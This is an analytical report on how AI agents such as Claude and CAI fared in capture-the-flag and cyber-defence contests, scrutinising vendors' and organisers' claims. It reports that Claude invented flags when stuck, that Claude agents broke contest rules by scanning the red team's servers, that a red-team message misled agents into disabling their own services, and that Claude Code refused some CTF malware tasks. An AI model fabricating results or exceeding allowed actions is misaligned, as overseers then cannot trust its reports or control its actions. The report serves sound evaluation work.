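Anthropic described Claude as "often placing in the top 25% of competitors". It placed that high in picoCTF, Hack The Box and Airbnb, three of the seven competitions. It finished in the top 36% in the first defence contest and in the bottom half in the second.

Anthropic's "top 3%" figure for Claude at picoCTF counts all 10,460 teams. Among the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge, Claude was in the top 5%. At Hack The Box, it was in the top 8% of registered teams and the top 19% of active ones. Claude ranked better at picoCTF by both measures, which is unsurprising for a contest that Anthropic describes as being for high-school students.

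### From a chat window to Kali Linux

Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force cyber officer who works on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, presented the entries at DEF CON on 9 August 2025 in a talk called *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*. He told Axios that the picoCTF entry began on a whim. He was in a hotel when he realised that the contest had started and wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges. He pasted the first one word for word into Claude.ai, the chat website. Claude solved it immediately after Lucas downloaded a third-party tool it needed. Axios calls picoCTF Claude's first competition, but according to Anthropic's dates, the first defence contest was a month earlier.

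Anthropic's chart of the picoCTF score shows which method its staff used at each stage. The score rose most slowly during the chat sessions, when Claude had to wait for someone to copy text back and forth. It rose much faster when Claude had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, and no longer had to wait.

The comparison wasn't controlled, because the staff used the two methods on different challenges and a chat stops whenever the person using it goes to bed. The order of the challenges probably didn't favour the tools, though, since Lucas started in the chat window and players usually solve the easiest challenges first. The chart is good evidence that relaying messages through a person slows a model down, but weaker evidence that the tools let Claude solve challenges it could never have solved in a chat.

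Axios reports that the staff gave only minimal help in these contests, usually when Claude needed software installed. Neither Axios nor Anthropic provides a log of the help given on each challenge, so it is unclear how many of the 32 picoCTF challenges Claude would have solved alone.

### Thirty-two minutes late

The researcher running Claude in the Hack The Box contest was moving into a new apartment and started its script 32 minutes late. Axios reported that he was "a few minutes" late because he was moving a couch. Since speed broke ties, the delay lowered Claude's rank but didn't reduce the number of flags it captured. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have finished 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams if it had started on time.

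Those two figures don't fit Palisade's standings. Petrov and Volkov list other agents in 20th and 21st place, so an agent that overtook both would have finished 20th or better. An agent in 22nd place would have been third among the AI teams at best. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It may have ranked the teams slightly differently, since its count of teams also differs from Palisade's.

The recalculation also favors Claude, because Anthropic corrected only for its own late start. The contest opened at 15:00 UTC on a Friday, close to midnight in much of East Asia, so some human teams probably started late too. The corrected times are a reasonable estimate of how fast Claude worked once it was running, but Claude did not earn 22nd place in the contest.

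Claude was fast partly because Anthropic ran copies of it in parallel. Anthropic suggests that one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still, and argues that adding agents is easier than finding more human experts. That is a fair point about what an attacker or a security company could do with the model. But running copies in parallel makes the comparison with a human team harder to interpret, since Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran.

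### Thirteen flags in an hour, then two in two days

Airbnb's contest in June was invite-only, for teams of at most five people from top technology companies. After 60 minutes, Claude had solved 13 of the 30 challenges and was in fourth place. Over the next two days, it solved two more and fell to 39th.

At Hack The Box, the agents stopped scoring because they had almost run out of challenges, but at Airbnb, Claude slowed down with half the challenges still unsolved. After the first hour, it was in fourth place out of 180 and had found 87% of the flags it would get. Dozens of human teams overtook it in the remaining time.

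Claude solved no challenges in the two hardest competitions, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. PlaidCTF is run by the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, the team that won the 2016 DEF CON finals, and its challenges cover areas such as binary exploitation, reverse engineering and web attacks. Claude made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF, and because they all failed, Anthropic expected little from the qualifier a week later.

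Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF when it was stuck, according to the abstract of Lucas's talk. The prompts for Imperturbable, one of the other agents at Hack The Box, included instructions against a similar habit. Invented flags do little harm in a contest because the scoring server rejects them, but invented answers would do more harm in ordinary security work, where there is often no server to check them.

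Anthropic points out that about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. But many teams register for an open contest and then barely play. At Hack The Box, 245 of the 403 registered teams (61%) didn't solve any challenges, even though the challenges were fairly easy. If Anthropic counted the PlaidCTF teams in the same way, many of that 70% may never have seriously tried, whereas Claude did. A score of zero also doesn't show how close Claude came to solving anything.

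### Defending a network

In the defence contests, a team has to keep its network's services running while attackers, called the red team, try to break in. The organisers also send business tasks, called "injects", that the team must complete in the meantime. Teams lose points when the red team succeeds.

Claude first competed in the eight-hour qualifier in February, where it placed 10th of 28. According to Anthropic, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams, which must have helped its rank. But the researchers had accidentally given Claude an outdated version of its tool for running commands, which hurt its performance. It is hard to say which mattered more, so the rank is weak evidence of Claude's ability.

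The regional final in March was harder, with 16 hours of play over two days against college teams that had qualified. Claude still worked only through a text terminal, but a better tool showed it something closer to what a person would see. The researchers also set up specialised "personas" for jobs such as hardening the network (closing off weak points before an attack) and responding to incidents.

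Anthropic reports that Claude's services withstood attacks that affected the human teams' services more heavily. Lucas' abstract also describes Claude as "successfully fending off red team attacks". But five of the nine teams finished ahead of it, so it must have scored worse elsewhere, perhaps on the business tasks. Anthropic doesn't break down the score. Claude's network was also easier to defend, because the human teams had to protect physical devices, such as vulnerable security cameras, that Anthropic couldn't reproduce in Claude's set-up.

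### Fish in the context window

One server in the regional final played an aquarium animation, with fish drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged on. Claude never got past the login. Lucas told Axios that a person would have pressed Control+C to stop the animation.

The failure came from how the harness handled memory. Whenever Claude's context window (the text it can take in at once) was nearly full, the harness passed Claude's summary to a fresh copy. The animation filled the window with fish almost immediately. The summary then described the fish, and the new copy had no record that its task was to log on to a server.

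Anthropic correctly describes this as a failure that no human would make, but the harness was partly responsible. If it had cut off long output after about a page, Claude would have seen only a little of the fish animation and kept track of its task, though it might still not have thought to stop the program with Control+C.

The other episode happened during a qualifying contest for the regional, and Anthropic understands it less well. The summaries had generally worked, but after a long run Claude stopped defending the network and began writing philosophy about it. It produced a "philosophical security status" that sorted the machines into categories of being and non-being and borrowed from Kant, Heidegger and Sartre. One line reads, "Inaccessibility is the highest form of defense". The text ends with a small program that only repeats "love of lockdown" every second, forever.

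Claude listed the website as down, the sales system as closed and unusable, and the router as dropping traffic. It also wrote that "physical access" was the way to restore the machines. Claude may have locked down the network so thoroughly that it couldn't get back in and could do little except describe the result, but this is only a guess from the text. If it is right, the mistake was the earlier lockdown, since teams in this contest have to keep their services available.

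Anthropic compares the episode with two others. Claude had what Anthropic calls an "identity crisis" while running a small shop for about a month, and two copies of Claude left to talk at length can drift into "spiritual bliss". All three happened in long runs. The problem is less likely in a capture-the-flag competition, because a harness can start each challenge with an empty context, whereas a network defender has to remember what it did hours ago.

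### Which models played

Anthropic's account refers only to "Claude", without specifying a model. Axios reports that Lucas used Claude.ai and Claude Code, and that Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. Sonnet 3.7 was probably the model used in the March and April contests. But the first defence contest took place before Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 on 24 February, and the Airbnb contest took place a month after it released Claude 4. The seven results may therefore come from two or three generations of models, and they don't form a trend for any one generation.

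Newer models have replaced all of these. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe its exploit-writing as "a step-change over previous frontier models". That is Anthropic's judgment of its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on CTF challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The two zeros from April 2025 are best read as a record of what Anthropic could get its models to do that spring.

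### Two more defence contests in 2026

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an account of any live entry after June 2025, but it did return to the defence contests. The most detailed description is an opponent's blog post, *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), about the Western Regional final of 27–28 March 2026. Qweary was on the red team and attacked the networks with a group of Claude agents.

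Two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which finished fifth of nine. Qweary believes this was the first all-AI defence team in a live sanctioned competition, though Claude had played in the same event a year earlier. Once again, the agents didn't have to defend the physical equipment, which this time included a camera, a thermal printer and an industrial control panel.

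The agents kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. Qweary estimated that the agents answered more injects than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of the answers to be nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete.

They were also easy to mislead. For an inject that required a printed message, the agents used an ordinary printer to print a letter to the red team, boasting that Claude never sleeps. The red team replied that Claude should look more closely at some of its own services and files. Another attacker then took down the agents' router, and once it was back up, the agents began switching off their own services in search of hidden malware. Qweary attributes this to the red team's message. The router failure happened at almost the same time and may have contributed, but the result resembles the locked-down network of February 2025. The agents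 later broke the rules by scanning the red team's own servers, and the organisers had to intervene.

A month later, Anthropic's agents played in the national final as Team 11, according to Qweary (2026). The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts them seventh of 11. The other ten teams each had eight students and had won a regional contest. Up to 32 agents worked with little help from Anthropic's staff. Two experienced members of the red team concentrated on the AI team. The two used Claude Code for much of the attack, sometimes leaving it to run unattended.

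Claude placed sixth of nine in the 2025 regional final and fifth of nine in 2026, although Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in between. This doesn't mean that they had stopped getting better at defence, because in 2026 Claude's opponents could use Claude too. Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude usage, and it also supplied Claude to the red team, which used it to attack.

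## Agents in large public contests: Cyber Apocalypse, Dragos and Pointer Overflow

One week after Palisade's contest, two AI teams that had competed in it entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest with 8,129 registered human teams, and did much worse. In the autumn, Alias Robotics entered its agent CAI in two more public contests, and CAI briefly led one of them. Most of what is known about these runs comes from Alias Robotics, which sells access to its own security model, but some of it can be checked against the organisers' results and other teams' scores.

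### From 19 challenges to five in a week

Cyber Apocalypse ran from 21 to 26 March 2025. Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025* advertises difficulty levels from beginner to advanced, teams of up to 20 people, and categories that include web, binary exploitation, forensics and hardware. The rules on that page don't mention AI. Unlike the staged contest, Cyber Apocalypse counted towards CTFtime's world ranking, with a rating weight of 24.

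Palisade invited the AI teams from the earlier contest. Only Alias Robotics and Palisade itself took part, with four agents between them. Petrov and Volkov give their results on a board of 62 challenges:

| Agent | Solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 of 62 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 of 62 | 2,496 |
| Palisade Aider | 3 of 62 | 2,953 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199 |

Some challenges had more than one flag, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count CAI's result as 30 of 77 flags. CAI finished in the top 11% of registered teams and the top 22% of the 3,994 teams that solved anything. It was far behind the leaders, with 19,275 points against 49,175 for the team in 112th place, according to CTFtime.

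A week earlier, CAI and Palisade's Claude Code had both solved 19 of 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's harness wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required. The rank of 2,496th therefore mostly reflects the limits of Palisade's software. It also suggests that the 500 hours of work on CAI were useful.

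But the harness can't be the whole explanation. If two-thirds of the challenges needed a remote machine, about 21 did not, and Claude Code solved at most five of those. The local challenges were probably harder than the ones in the staged contest. Palisade may also have put less time into its runs, but Petrov and Volkov don't say how long the agents worked.

CAI's developers stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, and it had fallen to 859th by the end of the contest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that 72 hours were available, but the contest lasted about 120 hours according to CTFtime's dates. Nobody can tell from this run whether CAI would have kept climbing.

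The company also describes the increase from 19 flags in the first contest to 30 in the second as "rapid capability evolution". The first contest had only 20 flags, so CAI could not have captured 30 there. The number of challenges it solved rose from 19 to 20.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Because the agents left most of the challenges unsolved, Palisade could use the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, developed the method and had applied it mainly to software tasks.

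The first step is to measure how long each challenge takes people. Hack The Box starts the clock when a participant downloads the files or starts the challenge's server, and stops it when the participant submits a flag. The median of these times is the challenge's difficulty. The second step is to record whether the AI solved each challenge. The third is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the AI's successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

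P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a challenge, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as challenges get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two.

Suppose an agent tries six challenges and solves three of them. The values of h and β that make these results most likely are 60 minutes and about 1.06, which give the chances in the last column of this invented example:

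| Median human time | Agent's result | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | Solved | 90% |
| 15 minutes | Solved | 81% |
| 30 minutes | Failed | 68% |
| 2 hours | Solved | 32% |
| 4 hours | Failed | 19% |
| 8 hours | Failed | 10% |

The agent's horizon is one hour, although none of the challenges took people that long. Palisade found roughly the same horizon for the agents at Cyber Apocalypse.

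Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that AI agents can "reliably" solve challenges of an hour or less. That is too strong, because an agent's horizon is defined as the challenge length at which it fails about half the time. The hypothetical agent would succeed 90% of the time only on challenges that take people seven and a half minutes or less.

### Whose hour?

The estimate depends on who counts as an expert. If stronger players take half as long on every challenge, every t in the formula is halved, and so is the horizon. The agent in the example would then have a horizon of 30 minutes, even though its results are the same.

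Cyber Apocalypse was open to anyone, from casual players to professionals, so Palisade used a team's final rank as a measure of expertise. It repeated the calculation with different shares of the top human teams and got horizons of "a similar order of magnitude", which could still differ by several times. In the text, Petrov and Volkov describe the hour as the effort of a median participant, but their fitted curve uses the top 1% of human teams. These descriptions are not interchangeable, because work that takes one of the best teams an hour would probably take a median team much longer.

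The clock keeps running while a player sleeps or works on another challenge, which makes challenges look harder than they are. But it records no time for players who never find the flag, so the times for the hardest challenges come only from people good enough to solve them, which makes those challenges look easier.

In the paper that introduced CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues benchmarked it against the fastest person on each exercise, but some of the human times are strange. These people took almost ten days in total on the "very easy" exercises and about three hours on the "insane" ones. The number of exercises per level may differ, but the very easy times must surely include long breaks or some other delay. On these figures, CAI was 799 times as fast as people on the very easy exercises and slower than people on the insane ones.

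Palisade's one-hour estimate probably understates what AI agents could do in March 2025, because CAI stopped after three hours and the other agents couldn't work on most of the challenges. The estimate is close to METR's finding at the time that models could complete software tasks of up to about an hour, but METR used different tasks and human times, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The estimate is also old, and the AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that the one-hour figure no longer applies to the best models. To measure how much has changed, a newer estimate of the cyber horizon would have to use similar challenges and time similar people in the same way.

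### First place for an hour at Dragos

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, runs a yearly CTF about operational technology (OT), the systems that control equipment such as power grids and factory machines. The 2025 contest lasted 48 hours, from 29 to 31 October. Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year* reports nearly 2,000 players in over 1,200 teams.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, describe how CAI played. It ran mainly on alias1, Alias Robotics' own model, with occasional help from other companies' models. CAI took first place between hours 7 and 8 and finished sixth. Their scores for CAI and the eventual winner, Gr1dGuardi4ns, leave out deductions for hints:

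| Hour | CAI | Gr1dGuardi4ns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 13 | 15,100 | 17,100 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

Dragos published only the top five teams, so the only evidence for the sixth place is the company's account. That account lists the top five in the same order as Dragos does, and the scores match apart from the hint deductions. The result is therefore credible, and it is very good for an agent in a specialised contest.

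The sources disagree about the number of challenges. Dragos counts 33 and says that three teams solved them all. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 34, including a 600-point challenge that nobody solved. Without it, their total for the board falls from 20,500 to 19,900 points, which is what each of the top three teams scored before deductions. Dragos probably withdrew the challenge or left it out of its count. Either way, CAI missed only one challenge that anyone solved, a 1,000-point task called Moot Force. CAI's 32 solves included four trivia questions and an introductory task, together worth only 900 of its points.

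### The pause and the hints

Alias Robotics stopped CAI after 24 of the 48 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as a research decision that lowered its final score, but they later also mention diminishing returns and remaining challenges beyond its abilities. When it stopped, CAI had solved nothing for almost four hours and had already tried the only two challenges it had left. Moot Force is the only one it might have solved if it had continued. Another day might have been enough, since Gr1dGuardi4ns also had 18,900 points at hour 24 and solved it later.

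The company's other handicap was that CAI read every available hint at the start of each challenge and accepted the point deductions. Dragos deducted one point per hint on the two hardest levels and nothing on the easier challenges. None of the top three teams lost more than 14 points this way. CAI was almost 1,000 points behind third place, so the deductions didn't keep it out of the top three.

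The hints may still have lowered CAI's rank by two places. The teams in fourth and fifth finished on 18,900 points, which was CAI's score before deductions, and CAI had reached it first. If Dragos broke ties by speed, as most contests do, CAI would have come fourth without the deductions. But the hints must have made some challenges easier, so CAI might have solved fewer without them.

Alias Robotics' main claim about the contest is that CAI had a 37% "velocity advantage" over the top five human teams. CAI reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours, or 1,846 points an hour, while the top five averaged 1,347 points an hour. That average includes hxteam, which took over 20 hours to reach 10,000 points but finished second. Without hxteam, the advantage drops to 18%. Adamastor, the fastest human team, reached 10,000 points only ten minutes after CAI.

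The company also suggests that autonomous systems could cut the time to detect and respond to routine industrial incidents by at least 30–40%. The contest provides no evidence for that figure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that a CTF challenge has a known solution, whereas a real alert may be a false alarm.

### Who submitted the flags

Alias Robotics' promotional page *Dragos OT CTF 2025* says that CAI ran in "fully automated mode" but also mentions minimal human intervention. The company's paper states that CAI was not fully autonomous, because people had to fetch the challenges, submit the flags and give it "minimal hints".

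Because people gave it hints, CAI competed as a supervised agent rather than an autonomous one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they logged all interactions, but they don't report how many hints people gave or on which challenges. They do mention that people helped CAI with Moot Force, which it still failed. They blame CAI's slow start on the extra human intervention that several short challenges needed in the first hour.

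Their most detailed example is a 400-point reverse-engineering challenge. Its hints warned players not to run the program and joked that the task was simpler than string theory. CAI used the joke as a clue and ran `strings`, a standard command that lists the readable text in a file. It found the flag in plain text 26 seconds after starting. The scoring server received the flag about six minutes later, a delay that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute partly to the person submitting it. The example shows sensible use of a hint, but it is little evidence of how CAI would handle industrial systems. Awarding 400 points for a single command also helps explain how scores could rise so quickly.

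Human teams also had help. Dragos' staff answered hundreds of support requests during the contest, and their private replies ranged from small hints to advice on strategy. Readers can't tell from the scores how much of the work the human teams or CAI did without help.

Alias Robotics also tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several of the challenges. Claude Code refused some of the malware and reverse-engineering tasks, even when told in the prompt that they were part of a CTF. These refusals suggest that a general-purpose model's safety rules can lower its score in a live contest, as they did for some students using ChatGPT in 2023. They are weaker evidence that CAI, the company's own product, is more capable, although the company uses them to argue for it.

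### Fifty-one days late to Pointer Overflow

Four days after Dragos' contest ended, Alias Robotics entered CAI in Pointer Overflow, which had started on 14 September and ran until 16 November. CTFtime describes it as a contest for beginners and learners, with 80 challenges from very easy to extremely difficult. First prize was $200. The event had no rating weight because it lasted more than five days.

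Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI joined the contest on day 51 of 64 and solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours. It worked for 24 hours in total, in several blocks spread over 60 hours, and ended with 58 solves and 11,500 of 16,000 points. It rose as high as 14th place and finished 21st of 635 teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't describe how much people helped it.

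The organisers don't seem to have published a report confirming the rank, but other teams' results are consistent with it. CTFtime lists the human team *UWPSEC* in 33rd place with 8,700 points and another team in 183rd with 1,600. About 450 of the 635 teams therefore scored a tenth of the available points or less, so beating 97% of this field is less impressive than it sounds.

The company estimates that CAI would have reached the maximum score in about 80 hours, compared with the 31 to 54 days "required by human teams". But the organisers released the challenges in weekly sets of ten, and on that schedule the last set came out on 2 November, two days before CAI joined. CAI could attempt every challenge as soon as it joined, while a human team that played from the first day had to wait seven weeks for the last ten, so it could not have finished in 80 hours.

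The top three teams all reached 16,000 points within a minute of each other on 5 November. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams had run out of challenges they could solve. A simpler explanation is that all three had been waiting for the organisers to release or repair a challenge, or to correct the scores.

The estimate of 80 hours also assumes that CAI would have kept up its pace. After the first eight and a half hours, it solved only 14 more challenges in roughly 15 hours of work, and the 22 that remained were presumably harder still. The company also compares CAI's opening rate with the leaders' rate on their final day and gets a 17-fold difference. CAI started with every challenge available, including the easy ones, whereas the leaders had only a few left by their final day.

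In their retrospective on the year, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list Dragos among CAI's first places and say that CAI outperformed 99% of teams on average, but both claims use its highest rank during a contest instead of its final one. They conclude that Jeopardy contests are obsolete. They also write that CAI had lost places by stopping early, and that they rebuilt it to run longer before its next contest, NeuroGrid, against other AI teams.

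## Human and AI fields on the same new challenges

Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, the contest for which Alias Robotics had rebuilt CAI, in November 2025. It gave AI teams and human-only teams the same 36 new challenges and ranked the two groups separately. Tang and colleagues at William & Mary and IBM made a similar comparison at a campus contest.

Neither study compared AI alone with people alone. At NeuroGrid, people supervised the AI teams' agents, while the human teams were supposed to play without AI. At the campus contest, the agents were autonomous, but many of the human players had an AI assistant.

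### NeuroGrid's two fields

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 briefing for heads of corporate security, counts 1,337 human teams and 156 AI teams registered, of which 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge during the 72-hour competition. A team could be a single person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes playing alone and finishing in the top four of the human field.

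The challenges covered nine domains and four difficulty levels. Besides the usual categories, they included blockchains, AI systems and secure coding. In secure coding, a player repairs a vulnerable program and gets the flag once the repair passes the organisers' checker. The AI teams connected their agents to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside tools, so the agents could start challenge servers and submit flags.

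Of the 958 active human teams, 441 (46%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 active AI teams (72.5%, though Hack The Box reports 73.3%).

### Where the factor of 3.2 comes from

Hack The Box's main result is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. To get this number, it calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. With the numbers of active teams filled in, the ratio for one challenge is

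(AI teams that solved it ÷ 120) ÷ (human teams that solved it ÷ 958)

The company chose this method so that the most popular challenges wouldn't dominate the result. But a challenge that very few human teams solved can produce a very large ratio. In one medium-difficulty challenge, players had to repair a bus-ticketing system made of four connected services. According to diemoeve, only three human players solved it. At least one AI team did too, and if four did, the ratio would be 10.6.

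The company's second headline figure is that AI teams had a 70% higher solve rate than human teams, solving 27% of challenges compared with 16%. The cover of the briefing says this figure is for teams that had completed a challenge, while the press release from Hack The Box attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams". The press release must be wrong, since 16% of 36 challenges is fewer than six and the best human team solved all of them.

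If the cover is right, AI teams that solved at least one challenge solved about ten on average, and human teams that did so solved about six. Including the teams with no solves lowers the averages to roughly 20% and 7% of the challenges, a ratio of 2.7. Much of the overall gap therefore exists because more than half of the active human teams solved nothing.

The ratio also shrinks towards the top of the two scoreboards. It is 2.84 for the top quarter of each field, 2.3 for the top 10% and 1.69 for the top 5%. The top 5% includes only about six AI teams and 48 human teams.

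The order reverses at the very top, where the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The human field was eight times as large, so it was more likely to contain an exceptional team, but no AI team solved every challenge even though they had three days.

Hack The Box treats these groups as career stages, using all teams to represent early-career staff and the top quarter to represent mid-career staff. Nothing in the contest supports this. A gifted student could finish near the top, well above a senior professional who tried only one challenge.

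### Difficulty, domain and speed

The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium challenges, where the average ratio was 3.89, compared with 2.40 on very easy challenges and 2.97 on hard ones. Hack The Box interprets the drop from medium to hard challenges as a sign that AI cannot overcome real complexity by brute force.

Three challenges that no AI team solved, each with a ratio of zero, explain part of the drop. 0ca, the developer of an AI agent called BoxPwnr, identifies them in *Neurogrid CTF* as one medium and two hard challenges. If each level had nine challenges, leaving out these three would raise the averages to about 4.4 for medium and 3.8 for hard, and the drop would be a little over half as large. Even with the zeros included, the AI teams solved hard challenges at almost three times the human rate.

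Two of the three were in binary exploitation. 0ca suggests that models may struggle in that category because debugger output fills the context window, which would be a weakness of the tools as much as of the model. The third was a blockchain challenge, The Bank That Breathed Numbers. diemoeve describes it as a system of several linked contracts, and in its story a thief empties the bank through tiny requests that each pass the checks.

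By domain, the ratio ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. It was 2.09 in coding and 2.17 in reverse engineering, and AI and blockchain challenges were near the top of the range. Hack The Box attributes these differences to a human advantage in creative work and an AI advantage in structured work, but forensics, which had the smallest gap, isn't one of the domains it calls creative.

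Each domain had only about four challenges, so a single challenge can change a domain's average a lot. At a ratio of 10.6, the bus-ticketing challenge would account for half of the secure coding result. The domain figures are therefore weak evidence about which kinds of security work AI does best.

Measured by the median time of the teams that solved each challenge, AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as human teams overall, 2.9 times as fast in the top 10%, and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%.

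Other accounts of the same data are less favourable to the AI teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower among all teams that solved at least one challenge. The press release says "lower-performing" AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in loops. Help Net Security may have applied that figure to the whole field.

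The advantage at the top is large enough that it is probably real, but it depends on when the clock started, which Hack The Box doesn't explain. If the clock started when the contest opened, a team running many copies of an agent would look fast because it could begin every challenge at once, while a person playing alone has to leave most of them for later.

### CAI's win and a misattributed time

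Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI won the AI contest with 41 of 45 flags. This is consistent with Hack The Box's figure of 32 solved challenges for the best AI team, because some challenges had several flags. CAI had 33,917 points after 43 hours of work, 1,925 more than the runner-up. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the reward as a "$50,000 top prize", while 0ca describes it as $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams.

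CAI convincingly beat the other AI teams, but there were no human teams on the scoreboard. CAI's developers still claim that it was 20 times as fast as humans, writing that it needed 64 minutes to score its first 10,517 points while human teams needed more than 24 hours. In their own results section, the team that took over 24 hours is 0ca, a rival AI team. They repeat the mistaken comparison with humans in the paper's conclusion and in its advice to industrial companies.

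Even among the AI systems, the results from the 24 hours reflect something other than ability, because 0ca started the contest with a free model to save money.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also blame design flaws for their rivals' slowdown. They calculate that 0ca fell from 834 points an hour in the first 12 hours to 163 in the last 24. But CAI also slowed down, from about 3,500 points an hour in the first six hours to about 350 after that. Any team that solves the easy challenges first will slow down later, and CAI differed from its rivals mostly in how much it had solved by the sixth hour.

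### What supervising an agent involved

BoxPwnr finished fifth with 38 flags. 0ca calls it autonomous and says the result came "without any manual intervention", but also describes moving through five set-ups as the contest went on:

| Phase | Set-up | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoxPwnr with Grok 4.1 Fast, a free model | 8 |
| 2 | BoxPwnr with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 |
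| 3 | Cursor, a code editor, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.1 | 4 |

The total of 30 includes one challenge in which the agent found four of five flags.

In the first phase, 0ca divided the 36 challenges among six machines, and BoxPwnr worked through them by itself. After that, 0ca did more, deciding which model to try next, starting the runs, watching for agents that had stopped, and encouraging them to try something else when they gave up. 0ca titled the third phase "Human-in-the-Loop" and called the approach "more interactive".

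Most of this work was management, and 0ca reports solving no challenge by hand. Still, BoxPwnr was supervised rather than autonomous. Telling an agent to continue after it has given up can determine whether it finds the flag, as can giving the remaining challenges to a stronger model. Of the 30 solves, 22 came after the first switch to a stronger model.

The fifth-place finish also reflects 0ca's budget. Codex entered only on the last day, when it solved two medium and two hard challenges. 0ca had expected models to fail on hard challenges and later regretted not running four agents in parallel from the start, with one runner for every challenge.

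0ca published the agents' full conversations for most of the challenges, so outsiders can check what the human contributed. Few other entrants have done this, and the amount of human help is unknown for most of NeuroGrid's AI teams.

### Who joined which field

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid "the largest controlled comparison" of AI agents and human performance on such tasks. The competition controlled the challenges and the time limit, but teams chose which field to enter.

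Entrants in the AI contest needed an agent and had to connect it to the platform. Some, such as Alias Robotics and 0ca, had spent months building agents for this kind of contest. The human field needed no such preparation, so it was probably much more attractive to beginners and people who only wanted a quick look. Part of the 3.2 is likely due to differences between the people in the two fields and would have remained if nobody had used AI.

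The same pattern appeared in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, where 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

Comparing only the top 5% of each field removes most of the casual players, which is a reason to trust the 1.69 more than the 3.2. It doesn't make the two fields comparable, because the best 5% of a field of specialists may be better than the best 5% of an open field. To measure the effect of AI, Hack The Box would have had to assign similar teams to the two fields at random.

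The company also doesn't explain how it checked that the human-only teams used no AI. If some of them did, the true difference between playing with and without AI is larger than the published one.

Because the scoreboards were separate, there is also no combined ranking. Hack The Box doesn't say how many human teams solved more than 32 challenges, so CAI's first place could correspond to second place among the human teams or considerably lower.

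### Second place at a campus contest

The challenges at the William & Mary contest had fixed point values, which made a combined ranking easier. The contest lasted 24 hours and had 95 players. Tang and colleagues studied 41 of them, mostly undergraduates, including 17 who had never played in a capture-the-flag contest. The published solve percentages imply 43 human teams.

The researchers tested four agents, each with three Claude models, for twelve configurations. The best was a proprietary agent from one of the top AI teams at NeuroGrid, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. The model fees were about $95.

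Tang and colleagues report that the agent needed "roughly four hours", but their average times for each category add up to 14.7 hours. The smaller figure might be when the agent found its last flag, before it made failed attempts on other challenges. Both figures are below the 24 hours that the human teams had, though a human team can work on several challenges at once, while the researchers added up the agent's times.

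The agents had some advantages. Each configuration got up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time, and the second-place result came from the best of twelve configurations. For Claude Code, the researchers also tried six versions of the prompt and reported only the most successful one. An entrant in a live contest can't choose which score to submit after seeing how each prompt performed.

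The result doesn't depend on one lucky configuration, though, since Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have tied for third place and the proprietary agent with Claude Opus 4.1 would have been fifth. It is fairly clear that good agents could beat most of this field. But this was one university's contest with many beginners, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the agents would do against experts.

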